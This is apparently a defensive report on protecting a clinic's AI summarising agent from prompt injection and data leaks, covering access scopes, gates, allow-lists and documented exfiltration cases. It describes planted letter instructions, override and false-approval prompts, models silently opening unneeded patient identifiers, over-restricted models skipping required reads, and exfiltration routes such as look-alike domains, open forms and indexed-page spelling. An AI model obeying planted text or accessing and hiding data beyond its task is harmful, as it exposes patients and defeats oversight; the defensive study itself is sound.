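An agent that has opened a second patient's record may mix up the two patients in its summary, even without an attack. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* reports that, in manual tests, models sometimes based an answer on an earlier note in the same session, especially if the two notes were similar. The researchers gave no rate for this. Limiting which records the agent can open and starting a new session for each patient would each reduce the risk.

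Once somebody files the summary, deleting the hostile letter no longer removes the false statement. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a second model would repeat such an error. They had one model rewrite a passage in each of 300 hospital admission records and add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility. Another model then summarized each hospital stay from the altered record.

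The main model tested repeated the false diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or an equivalent. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a clinic that monitored only those would miss the problem.

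The second model received no hidden instruction to repeat anything. The added diagnoses were also imperfect substitutes for real errors. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

### Which checks would catch the missing apixaban

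| Check | Would it catch the omission? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its source | No, because a missing drug has no statement to link | False statements that really are in the record |
| Ordinary code compares the summary with the clinic's medication list | Yes, if apixaban is on the list | Drugs named only in the letter; findings recorded only as free text |
| A second model looks for important facts missing from the summary | Possibly | Frequent ordinary omissions hide the attack; the model may read the hostile text too |
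| A clinician reads only the summary | Probably not | The summary looks complete |
| A clinician compares the summary with the letter | Yes, if they read the whole letter | Takes much of the time the summary was meant to save |

Source links work best against invented facts. If the summary lists an allergy, the nurse can follow the link to check that the record mentions it. If the allergy comes from a sentence in faint type, a link to an image of the original page would show what looks like blank paper, which should make the nurse suspicious. But if the link opens only the extracted text, the sentence would look like any other. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for a record summariser, proposes such links for a future version but has not tested them.

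The comparison with structured data is simple to define. If *L* is the set of drugs on the clinic's list and *S* the set in the summary, the software reports

missing = L \ S and added = S \ L

where *L \ S* means the drugs in *L* that are not in *S*. The software should fetch the list itself, because a model that has read the hostile letter might alter it. It also has to recognise that Eliquis is a brand name for apixaban.

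An added drug may be correct, since another doctor could have just prescribed it. The more dangerous case is a new prescription that appears only in the letter. If another doctor started the patient on apixaban last week and the clinic's list is out of date, the drug is in neither *L* nor *S*, so the check detects no error.

Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR looks for omissions in free text. They trained a small model on past summaries by clinicians to predict which sentences in a record belong in a summary. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians looked at ten suspected omissions per summary and confirmed an average of 5.6. The average was 3.3 for a version that also used a language model for the ranking. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

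The small model only scores sentences, so a planted command cannot give it a new task, although hostile wording might affect the scores. The language model that makes the final comparison could be vulnerable to injection. Lin and colleagues tested the system on hospital stays and ordinary omissions, not on referral letters or attacks.

A separate check can also help catch false advice. When a model had followed planted text, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the text in 84% to 89% of cases, and they based a defence for teams of medical agents on this result. The method relies on the recorded findings being true, so it would be weaker against a letter with a forged laboratory result.

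Some researchers look for signs of manipulation inside the model. Hauke and colleagues used a second model to translate Gemma-3's internal activity into words, and a judge that read this translation caught 49 of the 50 summaries altered by the fake style guide. The judge caught only 7 of the 50 nifedipine recommendations made with the imitated markers. A clinic that rents a commercial model cannot use this method because it does not have access to the model's internal activity.

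Clinician review is the most common safeguard, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, which is probably more often than a clinic would tolerate from a real product.

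Training physicians in AI did not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a model's advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

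Specialists did better in a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the model's answers. When they worked with the model, they usually identified such statements, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. But these errors were accidental and in the cardiologists' own field, and a reader can at least see a false statement and question it.

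For the clinic agent, the nurse's review would probably work better if the screen showed the original letter and the software's list of missing and added drugs beside the summary. The nurse could then ask why apixaban was missing from the summary, instead of having to notice its absence in a list that looks complete.

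## Limiting the data the agent can reach

An agent cannot leak a record that the server does not send it, or mix that record into another patient's summary. Limiting the data therefore protects against both theft and misuse, even when the model follows malicious instructions in a letter. The table lists the options for the clinic agent, starting with the one that removes the most data.

| Choice | A possible limit for the clinic agent | What can enforce it |
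|---|---|---|
| Which patients | The patient whose chart the nurse has open | A credential for that patient only |
| Which kinds of data | Letters, medications, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results | Access scopes on the server |
| Which fields | Drug, dose and start date, but no address or insurance number | A tool that returns only named fields |
| What time span | The last two years, plus anything still active | A date range that the tool's code adds |
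| How long the data stay | Until the nurse closes the summary | A credential that expires, a new conversation for each patient, and no memory |

### One patient instead of 8,000

Record systems that use FHIR can give an app a credential for a single patient. HL7's *SMART App Launch* specification expresses permissions as scopes, short strings that define what an app may do. A scope that begins with `patient/` covers one patient. A `user/` scope covers the data that the logged-in person may see, which for a nurse at the clinic could be all 8,000 charts. A `system/` scope is for software that runs without a user, and the organisation decides which records it covers.

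With a patient scope, the clinic agent would work like this:

1. The nurse opens a patient's chart and starts the agent from there.
2. The agent's software asks the record system for access and passes on a code that identifies the nurse's session.
3. The record system returns an access token, which is a temporary credential, and the identifier of the patient whose chart is open.
4. The software attaches the token to every request for data. If a hostile letter makes the model ask for someone else's medications, the token does not cover that patient, and the server should not return them.

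The nurse chooses the chart before the model reads the letter, and that choice determines which patient's records the agent can reach. The model doesn't need to see the access token, and the clinic can remove the patient search tool.

This limit depends on someone matching the letter to the right chart. If reception files it under the wrong patient, the agent will read that patient's data with a valid token. Some systems also link one patient record to another, such as when a hospital has registered the same person twice. HL7 requires servers that support such links to document how the links affect access.

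An agent that processes a batch of letters overnight runs without a nurse or an open chart, so it would probably need a `system/` scope. The clinic can still get most of the protection of single-patient access if its own code sets the patient number for each letter and the model cannot supply a different one.

### What the patient limit is worth

A rough formula for the number of charts that one hostile letter exposes, on average, is

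expected exposure = p × x × N

Here *p* is the chance that the agent obeys the letter, *x* is the chance that the data can then leave the system, and *N* is the number of charts the agent can reach. Suppose the agent obeys 2% of hostile letters and the data can always leave, so *p* is 0.02 and *x* is 1.

| Access | Charts in reach | Expected charts exposed per hostile letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clinic | 8,000 | 160 |
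| The nurse's patients that day | 25 | 0.5 |
| One patient | 1 | 0.02 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 2% rate is higher than the 0.1% measured for single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, and far lower than the rates Gray Swan's stronger attacker reached against some other Claude models. At 0.1%, the expected exposure would be 8 charts with a whole-clinic credential and 0.001 with a one-patient credential. Switching to the one-patient credential would cut expected exposure by a factor of 8,000 whatever the value of *p*, while switching to a model that follows injected instructions a twentieth as often would cut it by a factor of 20.

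The formula's average of 160 charts is misleading, because 98 letters in 100 would expose nothing and the other two would expose every chart. The formula also assumes that an agent that obeys injected instructions will copy everything it can reach. Opening 8,000 charts one at a time takes thousands of tool calls, and a narrow outbound channel would slow the theft further. If the clinic's software allowed only 50 charts per task, the expected exposure would fall to one chart. But a search by diagnosis could reveal many patients without opening any charts.

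The clinic also cannot simply multiply by the number of letters, because a second successful letter mostly exposes the same charts. If 15 letters succeeded or failed independently, the expected number of different charts exposed would be 8,000 × (1 − 0.98^15), or about 2,090, rather than the 2,400 that multiplication gives. The letters would probably not be independent, because some agents are much weaker than others.

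The formula also treats all charts as equal. Someone who forges a referral letter to learn whether a particular person has HIV needs only that person's chart, and a one-patient credential still lets the agent read it. Blocking the route by which data leaves would stop this attacker, because *x* would then be zero.

### Kinds of data, fields and dates

The rest of a scope narrows the access further. In `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs`, `AllergyIntolerance` is the kind of data, and `r` and `s` permit reading and searching. Creating, updating and deleting require other letters, so omitting those letters also makes the credential read-only. A scope can end with a filter, for example to allow laboratory results but no other observations.

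An asterisk in place of a specific kind of data grants access to every kind. HL7 warns that this includes kinds the server may add later, such as genetics. A clinic can avoid granting that future access by listing the kinds of data it needs.

Servers differ in which filters they accept. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires certified US systems to support filters for several categories of diagnosis and observation, including laboratory results, vital signs and social history. For documents, it recommends but does not require a filter that picks out clinical notes. The clinic agent's main input is a document, so permission to read one referral letter may in practice let it read every document in the chart. To avoid this, the clinic's own code could fetch the letter the nurse has selected and pass its text to the model, which would have no document tool.

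Scopes can't be limited to individual fields. Permission to read a patient's demographic record normally covers the name, address and telephone number, unless the server removes some of them under its own rules. The clinic can instead filter the fields in the tool. For example, a medication tool could fetch the full prescription record but return only the drug, dose and start date to the model. The tool still has access to the rest of the record, so a bug or an update could expose the other fields.

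The tool's code can also set the date range. If the model supplies the dates, malicious instructions in a letter can lead it to request 30 years of records. A fixed range prevents this, but the tool should also return older entries that are still active. Otherwise a patient who started apixaban five years ago and still takes it would appear not to.

### How long the data stay

Data the agent fetches stays in the conversation, so it can leak at any later point in the task. Starting a new conversation for each patient limits this risk, as long as the agent has no memory that carries data between conversations.

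An agent's access can also be limited by how long its credential lasts. Under SMART App Launch, software can request `online_access`, which lets it renew its token while the user remains online, or `offline_access`, which lets it keep renewing the token after the user has left. An agent that only answers nurses' requests does not need `offline_access`.

An expired credential does not erase what the agent has already read. When someone disconnects a source from Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data in the chat history remains until the user deletes those conversations. A clinic therefore has to ask its supplier both how long the connection lasts and how long the supplier keeps conversations.

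### What happens when the limit is only an instruction

A server-enforced scope is a more reliable limit than an instruction in the agent's prompt to open only the records it needs. The server enforces the scope by comparing a request with a token, so nothing in a letter can change the result. The model reads the prompt instruction and the letter as text, so text in the letter could override the instruction.

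In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured how well such instructions work. They created 100 synthetic patients and gave medical agents three tools. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers or dates. The third, the PHI tool, returned ten kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Each identifier was a canary, a made-up value that the researchers could search for in the agent's answer.

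Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as looking up a record number, could not be done without them. The system prompt, which carries the operator's instructions, came in four versions:

| Boundary level | What the system prompt told the agent |
|---|---|
| B-00 | To gather all available information with every tool |
| B-01 | Nothing about limits on identifiers |
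| B-02 | Not to access identifiers unless strictly necessary |
| B-03 | To follow an institutional policy, based on HIPAA, that restricts the PHI tool |

At every level, the PHI tool was also marked as restricted in its own description. The researchers framed the requests in up to seven ways. One was a plain request, and others added urgency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, or falsely claimed that every tool call had approval. The researchers ran the whole set five times with different wordings on three models, and once on two others. Each run had 22,000 trials, for a total of 374,000.

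Lee and colleagues call a trial silent access if the agent used the PHI tool but no canary appeared in its answer. Let *s* be the number of such trials, *d* the number in which a canary did appear, and *n* the number of all trials on tasks that needed no identifiers. Then

- unnecessary access rate = (s + d) / n
- silent access rate = s / n
- share of accesses that the answer does not reveal = s / (s + d)

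The table gives the first two rates across levels B-01 to B-03.

| Model | Unnecessary access | Silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stricter prompts reduced unnecessary use of the PHI tool. Under the B-03 policy, the first three models used it unnecessarily in only 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. In 48% to 93% of the unnecessary look-ups, depending on the model, no identifier appeared in the answer, so a clinic that reviewed only the answers would have missed them.

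The extra data did not clearly improve the answers. For each of the three models, answers written after an unnecessary look-up scored about the same for completeness as the others, although the two AI raters agreed only fairly well on the scores.

The instructions worked well when the request was plain but badly when the user falsely claimed approval. Across levels B-01 to B-03, the three models used the PHI tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, compared with 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed approval. With a plain request, none of the models accessed identifiers silently under B-02 or B-03.

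Lee and colleagues tested only instructions that came from the user, not instructions planted in a record, so their rates do not show how often instructions in a referral letter would succeed. Developers train models to treat text from tools as untrusted, which should make planted instructions less effective, but Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake such text for the user's own words.

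The researchers decided which tasks needed identifiers without input from clinicians. Their software searched for exact strings, so it could have counted a paraphrased disclosure as silent access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were each run only once, and the models' reasoning settings differed, so the ranking in the table is only a rough guide. Silent access matters to the clinic because it puts identifiers in the model's input, where a hostile instruction in the next document could get the model to use them, but it is not in itself harm or a breach of the law.

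### A check before each read

The same experiment tested gates, which approve or refuse a tool call before it runs. Lee and colleagues took 5,188 calls to the PHI tool that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the B-03 policy. Of these, 1,356 were for tasks that needed no identifiers and 3,832 were for tasks that did. Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials on tasks that needed no identifiers.

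| Gate | Silent access that remained | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro checks its own calls | 0.02% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 checks them | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are a best case. All the gates used the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks, so the fixed rule could not be wrong. A clinic would have to write its own criterion, and some requests would not fit it. The researchers also did not test whether an agent would try again or get around the gate after a refusal.

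The gates that used a model were given the user's request and the agent's reasoning, but no patient data. In the experiment, the agent wrote that reasoning before it had read any records. The clinic agent would often propose a call after reading the letter, so it could repeat the letter's false justification in the reasoning it gave the gate. A rule based on the task avoids this problem. If the nurse has pressed a button labelled "summarise letter", ordinary code can refuse every request for an insurance number.

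### Controlling what the model does with data it already has

Another approach leaves the data in the model's input and tries to control what the model reveals. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that stating a user's permissions in the prompt shifts a model's internal activity in consistent directions. Their method learns a small number of these directions and adjusts the activity along them while the model writes:

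h′ = h + α Rᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh

In this formula, *h* is the model's internal state at one layer, and *R* extracts *z*, the small part of *h* that varies with permissions. The method replaces *z* with *z′*, a version corrected for the user's permission level, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. In the more effective of the method's two variants, *z′* = *Wz* + *b*, with *W* and *b* learned for each permission level.

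Sun and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 documents from a dataset that imitates a medical organisation, with four roles, including practitioner and accountant. They counted an answer as a leak if it disclosed anything beyond the user's permission level.

| Control | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
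| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Other tests used prompts that told the model to ignore the rules or to pretend that the user was an administrator. In these tests, Llama leaked data in 14.0% of its answers with permission rules in the prompt, compared with 1.0% with PERMIT. Accuracy was about the same either way.

This is more evidence that permission rules in a prompt are weak, at least in small models. PERMIT has limited use as a control for the clinic. It changes the model's internal activity, so it would not work with a rented commercial model. The tests measured what the model wrote in answers, not which tools it called. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to ordinary access control rather than replacing it.

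### How consumer products have moved the boundary

OpenAI initially kept health chats separate from other chats. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) describes a space with its own files, connected apps and memories. Chats in this space could use context from other chats, but health information could not pass the other way. Search and the Deep Research mode still worked inside the space, so the separation limited which conversations held health data but did not block every way for that data to leave.

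In July, OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asked for permission first. The company explained that among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the separate space. Someone looking for a recipe, for example, might want ChatGPT to consider their allergy.

The default changed again on 14 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT now follows the user's general plugin setting for new connections, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. Under that setting, ChatGPT uses health data whenever relevant without asking, except before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. Unlike July's figure, which counts conversations,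 this one counts users.

Both figures measure convenience rather than risk. The July change probably reduced protection more than the September one. A separate space keeps health data out of other conversations whatever the user clicks, whereas a permission request works only if the user refuses at the right moment, and few developers did in Anthropic's test. Users who want more control can still have ChatGPT always ask permission, or keep health conversations in a project with its own memory.

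HealthEx's connector for Claude instead limits data by having Claude retrieve parts of the record only as the user asks questions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reports that Claude requests only the categories most likely to be relevant, such as medications or recent laboratory reports. If the relevance is unclear, Claude can ask the user whether to look further.

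Retrieval on demand keeps most of the record out of most conversations. But Claude chooses which categories to request, so an instruction planted in a doctor's note could lead it to request more. Users can set firmer limits when they connect their records. According to Anthropic, they can leave out a provider entirely and, at hospitals that use Epic's record software, untick individual kinds of data. Everything is ticked by default, and HL7 notes that people often select every permission when an app offers to do it for them. Anthropic also requires separate consent for every other connector in a conversation about HealthEx data, which makes it harder for the data to reach another service unnoticed.

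### What the law requires

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires a covered entity to take reasonable steps to limit its uses, disclosures and requests for PHI to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose", according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. The regulation, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces, places the same duty on business associates, the contractors that handle PHI for a covered entity. This includes an AI company that processes a clinic's records under such a contract.

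The standard does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for that purpose. A practice that sends the clinic a referral letter, for example, does not have to trim it. HHS's *FAQ 208* explains that the standard still applies when an organisation uses PHI internally for treatment, although people often describe the exemption as covering all treatment. The standard therefore applies when the clinic agent reads the clinic's own charts for a nurse.

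The standard lets the clinic adopt policies that give certain roles access to entire records for treatment. Such a policy must state this explicitly and justify it, but HHS does not require a separate justification for each record. HIPAA therefore does not clearly require a one-patient credential or a check before each tool call. Lee and colleagues present their test of necessity as a stricter rule that an institution may choose to impose on its agents. HHS's main guidance, last reviewed in 2013, covers access by staff, not by software that chooses what to open.

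The main European rule is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. It also allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics.

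In the European Union, Article 25 applies the principle by requiring organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can access the data. The board of Europe's data protection authorities adds in a summary that users should have to intervene to increase the scope of processing (EDPB, 2026).

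Neither article exempts treatment. Treatment can make access to a full chart necessary, but a European clinic would have to show why summarising one letter requires access to 8,000 charts. Limiting the agent by default to one patient's recent data, and letting the nurse widen that access, fits the rule much better.

### What narrow access costs

Limiting access can hide information the agent needs. A two-year limit could hide an old reaction to an anaesthetic, and a one-patient credential could hide a mother's record when the patient is her newborn. Narrow access can also make the agent easier to mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that false statements misled the model much less often when it also had true information that contradicted them. If the clinic withholds older laboratory results, the agent may have nothing that contradicts a false claim in the letter.

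These drawbacks come mostly from limits within a chart. Other patients' records rarely help with a summary, so restricting the agent to one patient removes most of the exposure and very little useful information. The clinic can set looser limits on the dates and kinds of data for that patient, especially if it has blocked the ways an attacker could get data out.

Limits can also stop the agent from reading what it needs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls to the PHI tool at any level. But under the B-02 instruction, it left out 15.4% of the calls its tasks required, even though no gate or server had refused them. A nurse who asked for a patient's insurance number might not get it, so a clinic should test required reads as well as forbidden ones.

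Free-text notes are harder to limit. Lee and colleagues could remove identifiers from their clinical tools because the synthetic data came in separate fields, and they acknowledge that notes are not separated this way. A referral letter usually has the patient's name, date of birth and address at the top, and may mention a relative's illness further down. Even if the clinic blocks the demographic record, the agent will still read most of this information in the letter. Letters can also reveal sensitive diagnoses, since a scope that excludes HIV test results does not hide a sentence about HIV in a specialist's letter.

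Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override any refusal, provided they give a reason and the override is recorded in the access log. Otherwise, staff may look for ways around the limit. For example, a nurse who cannot get the agent to open an old scan report might paste it into a public chatbot, where none of the clinic's limits apply.

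## Blocking outbound requests and filtering what the agent produces

An agent that can read only one patient's records still has access to that patient's name, diagnoses and letters, and an attacker can still plant instructions in a letter telling the agent to send them elsewhere. The clinic can try to prevent this by restricting where the agent's requests may go, whatever they contain, or by checking the text the agent writes and holding back anything that looks like a leak. Suppose the agent tries to open a page on an unknown site, using an address that ends with a patient's medications in scrambled form. A control on destinations blocks the request because the site is not on its list of allowed sites, whereas a content filter has to recognise the medications in the scrambled text to block it.

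Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared the two approaches on a simulated agent that held a made-up secret while summarising a web page containing planted instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B and no defence, the secret leaked in 21.2% of trials. When the agent could send requests only to a list of permitted destinations, the secret never leaked. They point out that this follows by definition, because requests to any other site are blocked. For a clinic, the difficult part is writing a list that permits the agent's work and nothing else.

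### No network, or a list of permitted sites

The strictest control on destinations is to give the agent no outside connection, as in the closed-network version of the clinic agent. The block has to cover domain-name look-ups and package services as well as web pages. The agent then loses access to live guidelines and outside drug databases.

If the agent needs a few outside sites, the clinic can use an allow-list, a list of the only addresses the agent may contact. Each request then goes through these steps:

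1. The model asks to open a web address.
2. Ordinary code extracts the site's name from the address.
3. The code compares that name with the list and requires an exact match.
4. If the name is on the list, the code sends the request. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt.
5. If the site replies with a redirect, which forwards the visitor to another address, the code checks the new address before following it.

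The exact match in step 3 matters because attackers can register names that resemble trusted ones. In two of Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o sent the secret to look-alike addresses in 40% and 70% of trials. Code that compares whole names would have blocked all of those requests.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared an allow-list with instructions to the model. The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and summarised web pages that contained planted commands. It sent data out in 88.1% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the answer shown to the user did not reveal this. The researchers then tested several defences, with 30 runs each.

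| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model never to follow web content | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of sites | 0% |

With the allow-list in place, the model followed the planted command in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every request. The test favoured the attacker, and a current model would follow such commands less often, but the allow-list result doesn't depend on how often the model follows them.

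This works only if the request passes through the code that holds the list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that web search and page fetching in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose desktop agent, bypass an organisation's network controls entirely. It adds that Anthropic blocks banking sites there by default but not healthcare portals. A clinic whose agent uses web tools that run on the AI company's servers has to set the limits in those tools. For Claude's web-fetch tool, Anthropic suggests turning it off, capping the number of requests or restricting it to named domains.

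### Trusted sites that accept data from anyone

Anthropic reports that most of its engineering effort on agent containment has gone into limits of this kind, and that many of its most surprising security failures also involved them. Allow-lists at several companies have worked as written and still let data out.

| Product | What the list allowed | Why an outsider could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
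| Superhuman | Google's document site | Anyone can create a form on it and read what arrives |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | Anyone could register the domain |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own programming interface | Anyone with an account can receive uploads |
| Google Antigravity | A site for logging web requests | Anyone can create a log and read it |

The Superhuman attack leaked medical and other messages to a Google form, even though the user's browser would load images only from approved sites. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that the approved sites included Google's document site, which also hosts forms. One answer from the AI leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and the user did not have to open the hostile message. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the affected features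 the following Monday. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported the same weakness in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI has fixed it too.

Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, in a web form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked about the entry, the agent followed the instructions and put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce restricted which domains images could come from, but its rules still allowed one that the company no longer owned. The researchers registered that domain and received the data, as Willison describes. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Salesforce regained the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted domains. According to The Hacker News (2025), the change also covered Salesforce's Einstein agents.

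Claude Cowork runs code in an isolated environment that can reach very few sites. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a hidden instruction could still make the agent upload a confidential file to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, without anyone having to approve the upload. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a different scenario also worked on Opus 4.5. Johann Rehberger had already described the underlying flaw in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

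Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the site. InfoQ (2026) reports that all the environment's traffic passes through a proxy program, which now accepts only the credential issued for that session. An upload with an attacker's credential therefore fails even if it goes to a permitted site. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable through it.

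Willison notes that the default list of allowed sites in Google's coding tool Antigravity included one built to record incoming requests for whoever set up the log, so an attacker did not need to find a way to misuse a reputable site.

In all these cases, the list controlled which site received the data, but a stranger could still read what arrived. A clinic should reject any site where outsiders can open an account, create a form or post a page, unless it can restrict the agent to one account or function. That rules out most file-sharing services, however reputable the company. A guideline publisher's ordinary pages are safer, because someone who writes a hostile letter normally can't see the publisher's logs. The clinic still has to check from time to time that the publisher owns the domain and that none of its pages forward visitors to other sites.

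The clinic could avoid most of this work by downloading its guidelines every night and letting the agent read the copies. The publisher would see the same requests regardless of which patients the agent dealt with the next day, so the requests could not reveal anything about those patients.

### Refusing addresses that are new

An assistant for the general public can't work from a list of twenty sites. Some products instead let the agent visit any site but refuse addresses the model has composed. Ayush Paul's attack on Anthropic's web-fetch tool got round this rule.

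Another gap in the rule matters more to the clinic. When Anthropic released the tool for developers in September 2025, Willison noted that it would also open any address in the results of the developer's own tools. The clinic agent receives referral letters as tool results, so an attacker could have put addresses in a letter, and the agent could have revealed a fact by choosing which one to open.

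OpenAI described a stricter test in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, software that finds web pages by following links, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image automatically, OpenAI's software looks for the exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

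An address that ends with a patient's medications will fail the test, because no such page was public before the agent wrote the address. OpenAI preferred this test to a list of reputable sites partly because reputable sites often redirect visitors. It also expected a strict list to produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that the test leaves one leak. An agent can still spell out data by visiting pages that each stand for a letter or digit, provided the crawler has indexed them all. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger adds that many websites already have 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could use thousands. With 8,000 indexed pages, a single visit could identify one of the clinic's 8,000 patients.

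Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing each page briefly so that a repeat visit sends no request. That would limit bulk theft. With 36 pages and no repeats, a session can carry at most about 140 bits, or roughly 27 characters. It would do much less for a single fact, since three different pages visited in order still give

36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840

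possible messages, more than five times the number of patients.

Rehberger also doubts that every developer at OpenAI will apply the check everywhere it is needed. An earlier version, from December 2023, was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps. Even where the check is present, OpenAI promises only that addresses will not quietly leak a user's data. A page whose address passes the check can still contain false advice or hostile instructions.

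### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's most restrictive setting for ChatGPT, combines several of these controls. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as optional, for people at high risk of attack, and lists ChatGPT for Healthcare among the products that offer it. Personal accounts gained access in June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, a drafting workspace. ChatGPT cannot show images in ordinary answers. OpenAI calls these limits deterministic, meaning they apply regardless of the model's output.

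OpenAI lists the setting's limits. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain a planted instruction. The setting does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and Codex keeps its network access. On personal accounts, the user can turn the protection off for a single chat.

Connected apps are the most important exception for a clinic. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them in an organisation-managed workspace, so the administrator decides which apps and actions remain. The clinic would have to keep the app that reads its records, and OpenAI rates that kind of reading as medium risk even with a trusted supplier. The clinic would also have to decide whether to trust the supplier of any outside drug database that stayed connected.

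### What output filters look for

An output filter checks the agent's answers or tool calls before they take effect. The most dependable kind removes remote images and links from the answer, whether or not it contains patient data, so the nurse's browser has no remote address to request. This kind of filter restricts where data can be sent by editing the answer.

The filter can miss an address written in an unusual way, as happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the browser needs its own rule against loading outside images. PromptArmor recommended both measures after finding a leak in the workplace software Notion. It also advised Notion to make sure the service that fetches images could not forward requests to other sites.

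These filters must finish before anything appears on the screen. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of PromptArmor's findings, says that Notion asked users whether they trusted an outside address, but the browser had requested the image before they could answer, so refusing did not prevent the request. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* attributes SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Copilot, to a similar race condition while an answer was still streaming.

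Other filters look for the data itself. The simplest match patterns, such as three digits, two digits and four digits for a US Social Security number. They are fast and predictable, but they miss a number written in words, and no pattern covers all names or diagnoses.

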